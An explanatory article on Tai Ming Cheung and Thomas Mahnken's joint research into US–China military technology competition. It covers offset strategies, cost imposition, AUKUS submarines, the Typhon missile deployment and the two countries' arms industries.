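# Tai Ming Cheung and Thomas Mahnken on US–China competition in defense innovation

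## The authors, their joint work and the rivalry they describe

The United States and China compete to develop and build advanced weapons, and their competition extends to the laboratories, factories and investors behind them. Tai Ming Cheung, a scholar of China's defense industry, and Thomas Mahnken, a strategist and former Pentagon planner, have studied this competition together since the early 2010s. In a 2018 edited volume, they and eleven other contributors traced how each country's military technology programs came to focus on the other. In a 2023 report, Cheung and Mahnken judged which country has the better system for a long contest.

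They use "competition" to mean a relationship midway between cooperation and conflict, as Mahnken explained in their joint talk at the Richard Nixon Library, *An Emerging Technological Arms Race* (2018). Two countries can compete and cooperate at the same time, and competition need not end in war. He noted that Britain's rivalry with Germany led to two world wars, while its rivalry with the United States ended in friendship.

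### The two authors

Before becoming an academic, Cheung covered Asia from Hong Kong, China and Japan until 2002, first as a journalist for the *Far Eastern Economic Review* and then as a political and business risk consultant, according to *Tai Ming Cheung*, his profile at the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation (IGCC). IGCC is a research network that links the university's scholars with the Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore nuclear weapons laboratories. Cheung became its director in 2012 and, by the institute's own account, moved Chinese technology and defense innovation to the top of its agenda. He is now co-director with Neil Narang and a professor at UC San Diego. His books include *Fortifying China* (2009), on the country's defense economy, and *Innovate to Dominate* (2022), on whether China will overtake the United States as the leading technological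 and security power.

Mahnken's background is in strategy and military history. "I wouldn't consider myself a China expert per se," he told the Nixon Library audience. He was deputy assistant secretary of defense for policy planning from 2006 to 2009 and helped write two of the Pentagon's main planning documents, the 2006 Quadrennial Defense Review and the 2008 National Defense Strategy, according to *Thomas G. Mahnken* by the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA). He also worked in the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, which compares the long-term strengths and weaknesses of the United States and its rivals, and served in the Navy Reserve for 24 years. In March 2016 he took over CSBA, a Washington think tank on defense strategy and spending. He was still its president and chief executive in July 2026, according to a CSBA press release (2026).

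In their joint work, Cheung brings expertise on Chinese arms firms and the officials who direct them, and Mahnken brings a planner's method for thinking about rivals. Their institutional ties are closer than their main posts suggest, since Cheung is also a non-resident senior fellow at CSBA, which published the 2023 report.

Private foundations, government agencies and corporations fund CSBA. Cheung and Mahnken state in the 2023 report that the findings are theirs alone, and nothing in the funding shows otherwise. The funding still matters because they argue that the Pentagon should work more closely with private industry, and some of the institutions that pay for research at CSBA may have a stake in that advice.

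### The joint works

Cheung and Mahnken have produced four main pieces of joint writing:

- *Planning for Innovation* (2016), which they wrote with four co-authors for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), a body that advises Congress. It covers China's plans for technology, energy, industry and defense.
- *The Gathering Pacific Storm* (2018), the edited volume, with contributors from the United States, China and Russia. Cheung wrote the introduction, Mahnken wrote a chapter on how to analyze long-term rivalries, and the two wrote the conclusion together.
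- *The Grand Race for Techno-Security Leadership* (2022), an article for the national security website *War on the Rocks* and a forerunner of the report that followed.
- *The Decisive Decade* (2023), the CSBA report, which compares the two countries' defense innovation and arms industries.

The 2023 report appears to be their latest joint work. CSBA's profile of Cheung lists no later one, but the profile is out of date and still describes him as director at IGCC.

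Cheung and Mahnken's subject widened between 2018 and 2022. Most of the 2018 volume concerns weapons and the military domains in which the two countries would use them. By 2022 they were writing about whole "techno-security systems", the organizations in a country's economy and research base that produce strategic, dual-use and defense technology.

### Anti-access/area denial

Cheung and Mahnken trace the rivalry to the 1991 Gulf War, when American forces defeated a large conventional army and made the military China's leaders had invested in look vulnerable. At the Nixon Library, Mahnken listed two further shocks, the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–1996 and the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during the Kosovo campaign. From the 1990s onward, China put money into weapons that could keep American forces at a distance.

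Strategists call these capabilities anti-access/area denial, meaning weapons and sensors meant to keep an opponent's forces out of a region or stop them operating freely in it. American forces cross an ocean to reach a war in Asia, so they rely on air bases near the fighting, aircraft carriers and satellites. China can exploit this reliance by threatening all three, without matching the American fleet ship for ship. Long-range sensors find and track a carrier far from the coast, and ballistic and cruise missiles then threaten the carrier and the runways other aircraft would use. Modern air defenses make the contested airspace dangerous for any aircraft that do arrive, and anti-satellite weapons threaten the space systems on which the whole operation depends.

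These weapons matter even if nobody fires them. In his chapter of *The Gathering Pacific Storm*, Mahnken wrote that two Chinese ballistic missiles that can attack ships, the DF-21D and DF-26, were already forcing the US Navy to pay for countermeasures. He added that China's other accurate missiles would force the United States to harden and disperse its bases in Japan and beyond.

### The three offset strategies

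The Pentagon responded by drawing on its history of offset strategies, which are plans to cancel a rival's military strengths through new technology, doctrine and organization. Cheung counts three such strategies in his introduction to the 2018 volume.

President Eisenhower's administration adopted the first offset strategy in the early 1950s under the name "New Look". The Soviet Union had far larger conventional forces, and matching them would have been ruinously expensive, so the United States relied on its lead in nuclear weapons to deter an attack. In the 1970s the Pentagon faced a similar imbalance in Europe, where the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact had the larger armies. This time it turned to conventional technology: precision-guided munitions, better sensors, stealth aircraft and the networks to connect them. A smaller force that could find and reliably hit its targets would make up for the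 difference in numbers.

Secretary of Defense Chuck Hagel announced the Third Offset Strategy in November 2014, together with a Defense Innovation Initiative to carry it out. The strategy was a response to anti-access/area denial and focused initially on autonomy and artificial intelligence (AI). Pentagon officials wanted machines that could learn to give early warning of an attack, and teams of crewed and uncrewed vehicles, such as the Apache helicopter flying with the Gray Eagle drone. Less futuristic work included a project to let a small guided bomb reach its target without satellite navigation, which an enemy could jam. The strategy also called for new operating concepts and forms of organization, since technology alone had not decided the earlier contests.

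The third strategy was riskier than the first two. In the 1950s and 1970s, the United States used a clear technological lead to offset an opponent's larger forces, but by 2014 that lead was shrinking. Mahnken warned in the 2018 talk that both countries were starting from much the same level in fields such as AI, autonomy and quantum computing, so China might get ahead.

The early funding was also modest. Fan Gaoyue, a retired senior colonel in the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, put Congress's allotment to the Defense Innovation Initiative at $0.4 billion in his chapter of the book. By his figures, American military spending on computer systems had risen from $6 billion in 1981 to $38 billion in 1990, under the second offset. The allotment and the computer spending are not directly comparable, but the gap between them is very wide. Mahnken observed in 2018 that the Trump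 administration no longer used the initiative's name, although the search for new technological advantages went on.

### From parallel programs to direct competition

In 2018, Cheung argued that the American and Chinese military build-ups had become a single contest. He and Mahnken wrote that the two countries' research and development had run in parallel, but that distrust was now linking them and each country would increasingly choose what to build with the other in mind.

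Cheung had good evidence for the American side of this claim. The Pentagon had long avoided naming China as its target, and it described AirSea Battle, its concept for defeating anti-access weapons, as a response to threats worldwide. The language changed with the Third Offset. In November 2015, Deputy Secretary of Defense Robert Work disclosed that the strategy originated in an office set up a few years earlier to study advanced capabilities "in the Western Pacific". Cheung remarked that only China was developing such capabilities there. Frank Kendall, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, had told Congress in January 2015 that China was fielding weapons designed to defeat American power projection.

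The Chinese evidence is less direct. Cheung conceded that official Chinese documents do not state whether the country's weapons programs respond to the United States. China's 2015 defense white paper discussed the worldwide race in military technology without naming the United States. Cheung relied instead on Chinese experts' writings and officials' reported remarks. Wang Jisi, an influential foreign policy adviser, had written in 2012 that some high-ranking officials openly called the United States the greatest threat to China's national security.

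The word "parallel" also fits one country better than the other. By Mahnken's account, Chinese leaders had seen themselves as competing with the United States for most of two decades, and throughout that time China had measured its anti-access weapons against American forces. The United States, meanwhile, had been focused on Afghanistan, Iraq and terrorism. On this evidence, the change in the 2010s was mainly that the United States began to respond.

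Cheung argued that the rivalry between the United States and China differed from the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union led alliances that were largely closed to each other, and their rivalry was ideological, geostrategic and military, whereas the United States and China trade with and invest in each other. Civilian and military technology now overlap more, so a commercial advance may have military uses, and economic tools such as industrial policy and foreign investment have become part of the security contest. This makes the competition harder to wage, because a government that restricts a technology to weaken its rival's military may also hurt its own companies.

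Cheung and Mahnken drew that contrast more sharply in 2018 than in their later work. *The Decisive Decade* described a growing rift, American efforts at "decoupling" (cutting economic and technological ties) and a struggle for dominance in a bipolar technological order, a picture much closer to the sealed blocs of the Cold War. Their 2022 article added another difference. They argued that the new race would far exceed the old one in scale, pace and cost, because China is much closer to the United States in wealth, skilled people and technology than the Soviet Union ever was.

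### The contest in space, in the air and at sea

If the two programs had merged into one competition, each side's choices in a given field should respond to the other's. The domain chapters of *The Gathering Pacific Storm* only partly support this.

The fit is closest in missiles and space. Kevin Pollpeter found the two countries in a security dilemma, in which the steps each takes to protect itself look threatening to the other, and he warned that it could easily become an arms race. Both were working to keep their own satellites operating in a war and to deny the other the use of space.

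Michael Chase and Oriana Skylar Mastro compared how the two countries allocated resources to military aviation, which aircraft they developed and how they planned to use airpower. They concluded that China had been competing with the United States for several decades, but that the United States had only recently begun to think about China directly and respond to it.

Bryan Clark and Jordan Wilson saw a similar imbalance at sea. China began in the 1990s with long-range radars and anti-ship missiles, then rapidly built up its navy, coast guard and maritime militia. The US Navy mostly kept buying ships and aircraft that could project power far from home. Clark and Wilson judged that the maritime competition was growing but still in its early stages. Together, these chapters suggest that the direct competition Cheung described in 2018 had begun, but that its American side was still incomplete.

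### Russian and Chinese responses

Vasily Kashin, who contributed the Russian perspective, thought that Russia and China might be moving toward a military-industrial alliance in which each depended on the other. He saw Russian companies working as subcontractors on Chinese weapons projects, significant Russian imports of Chinese components, and the first large joint programs, including a wide-bodied airliner. He thought the Third Offset, an American strategy aimed at both countries, could speed this up.

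Chinese military analysts had written hundreds of papers on the Third Offset strategy, and Fan Gaoyue's chapter sorts their views into three groups. Some thought the strategy was a trap, meant to draw China and Russia into an arms race on terms that favored the United States. Others called it a hoax to hide American weakness. The rest took it at face value, as an attempt to keep the United States technologically ahead and to protect its allies.

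Fan traced the strategy to American anxiety about relative economic decline, a changing world order, a more confident China and a resurgent Russia. He also doubted its spending priorities, arguing that people decide wars and that the United States might spend less and achieve more by investing in the skill and spirit of its troops.

Much of the detail about American plans in his account comes from a report that CSBA published in 2014, before Mahnken arrived there. This is a weakness, because a think tank's proposals are not government policy. The chapter is still useful because it records how a well-informed Chinese officer read the American debate.

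According to Cheung, China's official policy was to wait and see while continuing to develop weapons that exploit American weaknesses. The analysts who suspected a trap believed that the United States had lured the Soviet Union into such a contest in the 1980s. They had some reason for suspicion, because in the same volume Mahnken recommends cost imposition, a strategy that makes a rival's chosen course disproportionately expensive. His examples include American weapons programs that forced Moscow to spend heavily on air defense.

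## Competitive strategies: the 2018 framework and its advice to the US

In his chapter of *The Gathering Pacific Storm*, Mahnken sets out the method behind the joint work. A competitive strategy uses military power in peacetime to shape a rival's choices by exploiting the limits on those choices. Because this happens in peacetime, the important decisions are which weapons to develop, when to reveal them and where to deploy them. The United States, for example, developed stealth aircraft in secret and then revealed them, partly so that Moscow would spend time and money countering them.

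A competitive strategy has the limited aim of changing what a rival does rather than overthrowing it. Mahnken warns that peacetime strategists face more uncertainty than wartime commanders and may wait years to learn whether a move succeeded.

### Four families of strategy

Mahnken takes four families of competitive strategy from the strategist Bradford Lee. They can overlap, and a country may pursue several at once.

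Denial means convincing a rival's leaders that force cannot get them what they want. In the Cold War, NATO tried to use conventional forces and the threat of nuclear escalation to persuade Moscow that it could not invade and occupy Western Europe. Mahnken thinks accurate missiles, drones and anti-tank weapons now make denial easier for small states. He believes that Taiwan could harden itself against Chinese coercion this way, but that the Baltic states have too little territory to rely on denial alone.

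Cost imposition is meant to make accommodation look more attractive to a rival than an expensive contest. It can also lead the rival to spend money on things that are wasteful or harmless. The costs may be political and economic as well as military.

A third approach is to attack a rival's strategy, by leading the rival into self-defeating behavior or shaking its confidence in its plans. Mahnken's example is AirLand Battle, an American doctrine of the 1970s and 1980s that exploited the Soviet General Staff's need to plan operations in detail in advance and its fear for the security of the Soviet homeland. He thinks China's anti-access weapons similarly undermine the United States' confidence that it can send forces across an ocean.

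The last family of strategies attacks a rival's political system by exploiting its factions. After President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a missile defense program, in 1983, Soviet leaders argued over whether to compete in space weapons. Mahnken draws on the journalist David Hoffman, who suggested that the advocates of high-technology competition won at first but lost their standing when they could not build the weapons.

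### American bombers and Soviet air defenses

Mahnken's fullest example of cost imposition is the contest between American bombers and Soviet air defenses. American crews planned to fly high in the early Cold War but began switching to low-altitude attack in the late 1950s. The United States later bought aircraft suited to low-altitude attack, such as the B-1, and missiles that bombers could launch from beyond the reach of Soviet defenses. From the late 1970s, the Soviet Union deployed fighters and missiles that could shoot down low-flying aircraft. The United States then fielded stealth aircraft, the F-117 and the B-2.

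Each change made earlier Soviet investments less useful. Mahnken cites an estimate that countering the bombers cost the Soviet Union $120 billion over the Cold War. The Soviets deployed more than 10,000 surface-to-air missiles, tens of thousands of air defense guns and 15 types of interceptor. They built one of these interceptors, the MiG-25, to counter the XB-70, a bomber the United States never deployed. The money they spent on air defense could not go to offensive forces.

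The example is persuasive about the scale of the Soviet effort, but Mahnken gives no figure for American spending on the bombers. He argues that a good strategy costs a rival far more than it costs the country pursuing it, and the $120 billion alone cannot show that the exchange favored the United States. American planners were also reacting to Soviet defenses at several points, so both countries kept paying to replace weapons that the other had made obsolete.

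### Planning and judging a strategy

Mahnken lists five considerations for planning such a strategy. It must target a specific adversary, because a planner can exploit only a real opponent's weaknesses. It also requires enough information to predict the rival's response and to notice unwanted effects. He found the United States badly prepared on this point. During the Cold War, the US government translated Soviet military writings for its officers, but it made no comparable effort with Chinese doctrine, even though bookstores in China sold it openly.

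Third, both countries have limited resources. Planners tend to know their own constraints well and overlook their rival's, such as bottlenecks in its arms industry. Governments are also collections of bureaucracies with their own habits, and a strategy that requires a military service to do something it dislikes will probably fail. Fourth, planners should choose when to act and try to delay the rival's most dangerous programs.

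Finally, the rival will respond, so Mahnken suggests planning in three moves: an action, the competitor's response and a counter-action. The first move should aim to draw out a particular response. The actual response reveals something about the rival, which informs the third move. In the bomber contest, low-altitude attack prompted new Soviet defenses, and stealth aircraft then made those defenses less useful.

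He offers three measures of success:

- Costs: the strategy costs the rival disproportionately more than the initiator, and eventually enough to change its behavior.
- Options: the initiator has more choices, and the rival has fewer attractive ones.
- Initiative: the initiator sets the pace and scope of the competition, and the rival reacts.

By these measures, Mahnken judged that the United States had recently performed poorly. Al Qaeda, Russia and China had imposed costs on it, Russian and Chinese modernization had narrowed its options, and in several areas it was reacting to others. He compared its position to that of the 1950s rather than the 1980s, meaning it was still in the early stages of forming a long-term strategy.

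### The advice to the United States

In the book's conclusion, Cheung and Mahnken recommended that the United States seek an advantage over China in four areas:

- Geography: use the island barrier of Japan, Taiwan and the Philippines to restrict China's access to the Western Pacific in a crisis or war. The United States and its allies would place sensors and missiles along it.
- Alliances: share more intelligence, strengthen ports and airfields, and give allies mines, anti-ship missiles and precision rockets to resist an invasion. Cooperation on undersea warfare would include submarines for Australia.
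- Technology: protect forces against precision weapons, put more strike weapons on submarines, and develop autonomous systems that depend less on vulnerable communications. The United States should also restrict China's access to strategic technologies.
- Doctrine: exploit the PLA's centralized approach to war and its belief that planners can predict how a conflict will unfold, so that Chinese leaders become less sure they could control one.

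They hoped these measures would make maritime expansion more expensive for China and perhaps turn its attention back toward the Asian continent. In the nearer term, they expected the PLA either to spend even more on anti-access weapons or to look for a new approach. Both responses fit the theory, so it is unclear what Chinese behavior would show that the strategy had failed.

### Submarines for Australia

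Cheung and Mahnken proposed that the United States sell or lease Virginia-class submarines, its current nuclear-powered attack submarines, to Australia. In September 2021, Australia, Britain and the United States announced AUKUS, a security partnership that includes such a sale. The proposal came before AUKUS but did not necessarily influence it.

AUKUS goes well beyond the 2018 proposal. The Congressional Research Service's *Navy Virginia-Class Submarine Program and AUKUS Submarine (Pillar 1) Project* (2026) describes the submarine project's three parts. Four American submarines and one British submarine will rotate through a port in Western Australia. The United States will sell Australia three to five Virginia-class boats and build replacements for its own navy. Australia will then build three to five boats of a new British-Australian design, bringing its fleet to eight. Congress passed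 the enabling legislation in December 2023, and the Trump administration reaffirmed its support in December 2025 after a Pentagon review.

The plan is moving ahead. In May 2026, the three defense ministers backed a change to have Australia buy three submarines already in American service, instead of a mix of new and used ones, according to the Australian Submarine Agency's *AUKUS Defence Ministers' meeting held in Singapore* (2026). The rotations are due to start in 2027. In October, the Pentagon named the USS Colorado as the first American boat to take part, according to Ceder's *Pentagon announces first US submarine joining Submarine Rotational Force-West* (2026).

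American shipyards are the main obstacle. The Congressional Research Service found that they had built only about 1.1 to 1.2 Virginia-class boats a year since 2022. They would need to build 2.33 a year to meet the US Navy's needs, replace the boats sold to Australia and reduce the backlog. The Navy began the 2026 fiscal year with 49 attack submarines, against a goal of 66. Under its plans, that number would fall to 47 in 2030 even without any sales to Australia.

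In November 2026 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which analyzes spending for Congress, concluded that selling nuclear submarines to Australia could reduce the American attack submarine force through 2060. "They are wrong," said Richard Marles, Australia's defense minister, pointing to rising American production, according to Reuters' *Australia Criticizes US Congressional Budget Office Over AUKUS Comments* (2026). Australia has committed A$368 billion ($243 billion) to AUKUS over three decades. *美国会报告：对澳出售核潜艇有损美自身力量* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, reports that an independent Australian inquiry urged the government on November 4 to end the submarine program, calling it the riskiest and most expensive defense decision in the country's history.

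These figures show a weakness in the 2018 advice, which did not discuss whether American yards could build enough submarines for two navies. Until production rises, a sale mainly moves boats from one allied fleet to another and adds few to the total China must counter. The rotations avoid this problem because they require no sale. Congress's researchers also describe an alternative in which the United States would buy up to eight more Virginia-class boats for its own navy and operate them from Australia. This would keep the geographic advantage but still depend on the same slow shipyards.

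### Land-based missiles

When Cheung and Mahnken wrote their conclusion, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty still barred the United States from having land-based missiles, conventional or nuclear, with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. They noted that the treaty placed no such limit on missiles at sea, and they wanted more strike weapons on submarines. They did not recommend leaving the treaty.

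The treaty ended in 2019, and the US Army now has a land-based launcher, Typhon, that would have violated it. Typhon can fire Tomahawk cruise missiles up to 1,600 kilometers. It is the longest-range ground-based weapon deployed in Japan, according to Xinhua's *Russia warns Japan over U.S. Typhon missile deployment* (2026).

The US Army's Typhon missile launcher first went to Japan for exercises, and China was already objecting in September 2025 (Chavez 2025, *China bristles at US Army's Typhon missile launcher in Japan*). A year later, the Okinawa Defense Bureau said a launcher would be stored at Kadena Air Base indefinitely, according to DeCamp (2026) in *Okinawa Town Strongly Protests Deployment of US Typhon Missile Launcher*, a report on the advocacy site Antiwar.com that cites *The Japan Times*. The launcher's Tomahawks can reach mainland China from Okinawa. The mayor of Kadena called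 the plan "totally unacceptable", and the town formally demanded its withdrawal.

This deployment follows the book's advice to put land-based strike weapons on the island barrier, and the weapons have a longer range than the treaty then allowed. It also shows the political limits of that advice, since the host community has to accept becoming a possible target. A launcher kept at Kadena would be within reach of Chinese missiles, so it would also need the dispersal and protection that Cheung and Mahnken recommended for other forces.

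### Restrictions on technology

Cheung and Mahnken also wanted the United States to update its controls on technology transfer, because China had become skilled at buying or stealing foreign designs. They argued that such controls would at least make China spend more time and effort to get the technology, and in some cases make it settle for less capable substitutes.

They wanted the controls to focus on technologies likely to matter most in battle. Their list included space and cyber capabilities, unmanned and autonomous systems, high-speed propulsion, advanced aeronautics, rail guns and directed-energy weapons. They did not mention semiconductors, which Fan Gaoyue, the retired Chinese officer, named in his chapter among the core technologies in which China was 20 to 30 years behind the United States.

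Chips later became central to American policy, and in October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the equipment to make them. These controls follow the book's reasoning but apply it further up the supply chain, to a component used in many weapons and civilian products. This wider reach could raise China's costs in many fields at once, but it also gives China a stronger reason to develop its own suppliers and reduces American companies' sales. Mahnken's three-move sequence is useful here because a control that looks effective at first may look worse once the rival has responded.

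Technology policy among allies, by contrast, has moved toward fewer barriers. At their May 2026 meeting, the AUKUS ministers supported narrowing the list of technologies that still need a license for trade among the three countries.

### Whether cost imposition can work on China

In the book's conclusion, Cheung and Mahnken expected China to focus on its own priorities and avoid being drawn too closely into "an action-reaction dynamic" with a more capable innovator. This is a serious challenge to the book's own advice, because cost imposition depends on the rival responding, and one that doesn't may escape much of the cost.

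They cite Zhang Xiaobin, an analyst at the agency that oversees China's defense industry, who warned that an arms race could push China into research it could not easily afford, in fields where it was poorly placed to compete. As an example, he argued that the Soviet Union wasted enormous resources responding to the Strategic Defense Initiative when its economy was already exhausted. He advised China to rely instead on its ability to concentrate money and people on chosen projects, as it had done with nuclear weapons, ballistic missiles and human spaceflight. Xi Jinping made a similar point in August 2014, when he said China should develop its own asymmetric weapons and not simply copy developed countries.

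China also has more economic capacity than the Soviet Union had, so it might manage an expense that strained the Soviets. By Fan's figures, the Soviet economy was half the size of the American one during the Cold War, while China's had reached about two-thirds. He put China's defense budget at 1.25 to 1.5 percent of its economic output, compared with 3.5 percent for the United States.

Even so, a country cannot ignore every threat. The Soviet Union could have declined to copy American bombers, but it could hardly leave its airspace undefended. China would likewise find it hard to ignore weapons that endanger its existing forces or the plans it already depends on. Zhang conceded that cheaper American unmanned systems and undersea weapons would put more pressure on China. Even if China does not respond to such weapons, they help deny it a quick victory. Cost imposition is therefore most promising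 where it overlaps with denial, and least promising where it depends on tempting China into a race for prestige or technological parity.

The prediction of Chinese restraint is also hard to reconcile with Cheung and Mahnken's view that each country would increasingly choose weapons with the other in mind. Both can be right only if China responds to American strengths with different kinds of weapons, as it did with its anti-access missiles. American planners would find that kind of reaction harder to steer.

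### The arms-race objection

In the same volume, Fan objects that a strategy designed to provoke a response will also provoke an arms race. He argues that the earlier offset strategies were aimed at a declared enemy in a divided world, whereas China was a partner of the United States or at most a potential adversary. Applying a Cold War strategy to China might turn it into a real enemy without bringing the expected advantage.

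Cheung and Mahnken supply some evidence for the mechanism Fan fears. They quote a 2011 study by analysts at China's Academy of Military Sciences, who believed that the United States already saw China as a potential opponent and recommended stronger nuclear, space and air deterrence even if this meant an "intense arms race". More recently, China's Foreign Ministry said that Typhon's deployment in Japan would increase the risk of confrontation and an arms race, according to Global Times' *Japan’s deployment of Typhon missile system another example of Japan’s accelerated remilitarization* (2026). That statement is weaker evidence, because a government has an obvious interest in discouraging weapons that threaten it.

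One of Mahnken's own historical examples also gives reason for caution. He describes Britain's naval program of 1898 to 1914 as an attempt to impose costs on Germany, and that rivalry ended in war. The example shows that a strategy can raise a rival's costs without getting the rival to accommodate, though it does not prove that the naval program caused the war.

His main reply is that the competition exists whether or not the United States chooses a strategy for it. China's build-up began well before the American response, so American restraint would not necessarily have ended it. He also argues that a government can influence what its rival buys. The Soviet Union could not spend the money it put into air defense on attacking the West, and an arms race in defensive weapons may be less dangerous than one in offensive weapons.

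This reply is stronger for some of the 2018 recommendations than for others. Mines and short-range anti-ship missiles mainly threaten an invasion fleet, so China has less reason to fear them if it does not attack. Tomahawks on Okinawa can strike the mainland, and China could answer them with more missiles aimed at Japan. Mahnken told strategists to follow the physicians' rule of first doing no harm, which is hardest to do with long-range strike weapons.

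## How the 2023 report compares the two systems and their arms industries

The shortage of submarines for Australia shows how much a competitive strategy depends on the industry that builds the weapons. In *The Decisive Decade*, Cheung and Mahnken compare the two countries' arms industries and the wider systems behind them. These techno-security systems produce weapons and dual-use technology, which has civilian and military applications, so they include computer companies and university laboratories as well as arms firms.

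Cheung and Mahnken call the American system "anti-statist" because the government mostly lets private firms direct innovation, though it intervenes when it sees an urgent need. They call the Chinese system "statist" because the Communist Party and the state own, plan and manage most of it. They admit that the distinction blurs in practice, especially in defense. They think the outcome of the contest depends on which country finds the better working relationship between state and market.

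### The American system

The Second World War brought government agencies, universities and companies together on weapons research. Vannevar Bush, who ran the wartime research office, proposed the National Science Foundation to keep that relationship in peacetime. During the Cold War, each armed service had its own research organizations, which competed far more than they cooperated. The government also paid for large laboratories such as Los Alamos, and the Pentagon and the services became the biggest funders of basic research. Officials worked closely with companies, sometimes with quick results, as when Lockheed's Skunk Works developed the U-2 spy plane with the Air Force and the CIA.

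After the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in 1957, US officials blamed the Soviet lead on fragmentation among the competing military services and created a central agency, now called DARPA, to invest in breakthrough technologies. The label "anti-statist" fits American weapons production better than research funding, and it is odd for a system that relied so heavily on public money and centralized under pressure.

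Cheung and Mahnken argue that these strengths have faded. In 1960 the Pentagon accounted for 36 percent of the world's spending on research and development, but by the start of the 2020s its share was 3.6 percent. That share can fall without any cut in the Pentagon's own spending if companies and other countries spend more. By the late 2010s, the five largest American technology companies were spending ten times as much on research and development as the five largest defense contractors.

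Many new technologies start in civilian companies, and the Pentagon adapts them later. Cheung and Mahnken accept that this saves money and gives the military a wider choice, but they worry that commercial firms will not develop things only the military needs, and may decide that government contracts are not worth the trouble. They found the Pentagon's remedies small. One fund for young hardware companies, launched in 2021, had $15 million a year, while a comparable British fund had $137 million.

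Some newer companies have since found military work very attractive. The arms revenue of Anduril and Palantir, two American firms that focus on artificial intelligence, grew by 115 and 67 percent respectively in 2025, according to *Global arms industry revenues reach record high* (2026) by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Both firms entered SIPRI's annual ranking of the world's 100 largest arms companies for the first time.

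### How long it takes to field a weapon

Cheung and Mahnken also describe American acquisition, the process of developing and buying weapons, as rigid and risk-averse. They cite Mike Griffin, a former head of research and engineering at the Pentagon, who said it takes 16 years to turn an idea into a working capability. China can supposedly do this in less than seven years.

Cheung's own 2017 study of four major programs contradicts the Chinese figure. The J-20 and J-15 fighters, the Y-20 transport aircraft and the Type 052C/D destroyer took between 11 and 18 years from project start to deployment.

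The American and Chinese figures are not quite comparable, because Griffin counted from the idea and Cheung from the start of a project. The Chinese times would be longer if they included early concept work. Four programs are also too few for a reliable average, and all four are large ships or aircraft. China may be faster with drones or missiles.

Even so, Cheung and Mahnken conclude that the United States is becoming "the tortoise rather than the hare". Their figures are evidence that American acquisition is slow, but provide little evidence that Chinese acquisition is faster.

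### The Chinese system

China copied its central planning system from the Soviet Union in the 1950s. Market reforms after 1978 loosened it somewhat, and since the start of this century the government has tried to set broad directions and leave more daily management to others. The state still owns most of the system.

Cheung and Mahnken credit central direction with many of China's main technological achievements, from nuclear weapons to high-performance computers. But it works only for a limited number of priority projects, as Chinese leaders intended, so its successes are weak evidence of how the rest of the industry performs.

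China's leaders want technological self-reliance, but the country has depended heavily on foreign technology to get there. Cheung and Mahnken call this "techno-nationalist dependence". Importing a proven design is cheap and safe compared with inventing one, and it lets engineers catch up quickly. The danger is that the supplier may stop selling, which has now happened three times:

- **1960s:** the Soviet Union abruptly ended its industrial and technical help. This badly damaged China's young arms industry but also forced it to do more for itself.
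- **1989:** after the Tiananmen Square crackdown, the United States and the European Economic Community imposed sanctions and halted military cooperation. The American ban on military technology is still in place.
- **Now:** relations soured in the late 2010s, and the United States has since restricted much more, including advanced chips from 2022.

After 1989 China found another supplier in Russia, importing tens of billions of dollars' worth of weapons, components and know-how from the early 1990s. Many of its fighters, air defenses and ships derive from Russian models. Russia is less able to help this time, so the present cut-off is a harder test of Chinese self-reliance than the previous one. Cheung and Mahnken expect the war in Ukraine and Western sanctions to make Russia a net importer of arms, although they think the two countries may work together on strategic weapons such as hypersonic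 missiles.

Cheung and Mahnken believe that cutting technological ties would hurt the American system far less than the Chinese one. This may be true of designs and know-how, but American arms companies also rely on Chinese materials. China mines roughly 60 to 70 percent of the world's rare earths and processes about 90 percent, according to *The SIPRI Top 100 Arms-producing and Military Services Companies, 2024* (Scarazzato, Tian and colleagues, 2025). Lockheed Martin, the world's largest arms company, warned in its 2024 annual report that Chinese export bans could disrupt its production. When China cut its exports of antimony, another critical material, by 97 percent in late 2024, prices rose by 200 percent.

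### The recovery of China's arms industry

At the end of the 1990s, China's arms industry was deep in debt, made mostly outdated weapons and struggled to win orders even from the PLA. China's military build-up then brought new orders, and the government restructured the state firms, relieved them of debt and let them raise money from investors.

Cheung and Mahnken report that the Chinese arms industry's revenue roughly tripled, from RMB 958 billion in 2009 to RMB 2,946 billion ($435 billion) in 2021. It rose by 143 percent between 2009 and 2015, but by only 27 percent over the next six years.

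About three-quarters of the revenue comes from civilian products such as cars, refrigerators and washing machines, so the total is a poor measure of weapons production. The civilian business may still help China's arms firms by spreading their costs and keeping factories and engineers busy between military orders.

### Selling shares to build warships

Cheung and Mahnken's most original evidence concerns asset securitization, through which Chinese state arms firms raise money by selling shares and bonds backed by their assets. They trace the first deal to 2013, when the China Shipbuilding Industry Corporation (CSIC) sold RMB 8.5 billion ($1.38 billion) of shares privately to ten Chinese buyers to acquire facilities for building warships. CSIC set aside RMB 3.3 billion for surface warships, conventional submarines and landing ships, RMB 2.7 billion for arms exports and projects that combined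 civilian and military work, and the rest for working capital.

CSIC said it urgently needed large technological improvements and new sources of money. A share sale let it expand without waiting for the state budget. Other state arms firms followed. By 2020 AVIC, the main maker of military aircraft, had securitized 83 percent of its assets, while the missile maker CASIC had securitized only 14 percent.

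*The Decisive Decade* gives inconsistent figures for how much money China's ten main state arms firms raised. The text puts the total at RMB 2.548 trillion between 2012 and 2020, but the yearly figures in the table, which cover 2013 to 2020, add up to about RMB 1.54 trillion. The extra year cannot explain the gap of about RMB 1 trillion, because Cheung and Mahnken date the first deal to 2013.

The table probably contains a misprint. It gives $27.3 billion for 2013 as RMB 288.4 billion, but at the exchange rate used for the other years this would be RMB 188.4 billion. Correcting it lowers the total to about RMB 1.44 trillion, which is safer to use because it fits their estimate that the sales raised an average of 17.6 percent of the official defense budget each year.

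Even the lower total is large, but it should not count as a hidden addition to the defense budget, because arms firms also have civilian businesses to finance and some of the money comes from state-owned investors and is therefore already public. The yearly amount also fell from 38 percent of the defense budget in 2015 to less than 2 percent in 2019. Such variation makes it difficult for a company to plan yearly production around this money, though it can still use it for a single project such as building a shipyard.

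### Weaknesses in Chinese arms production

Cheung and Mahnken trace many of the Chinese arms industry's problems to the Soviet model. China separated civilian from military industry, research from production, and arms makers from the soldiers who used their products. Different units still handle research, testing, purchasing, production and maintenance. Many of them must agree on a complex weapon, so decisions are slow and nobody is clearly responsible for the project.

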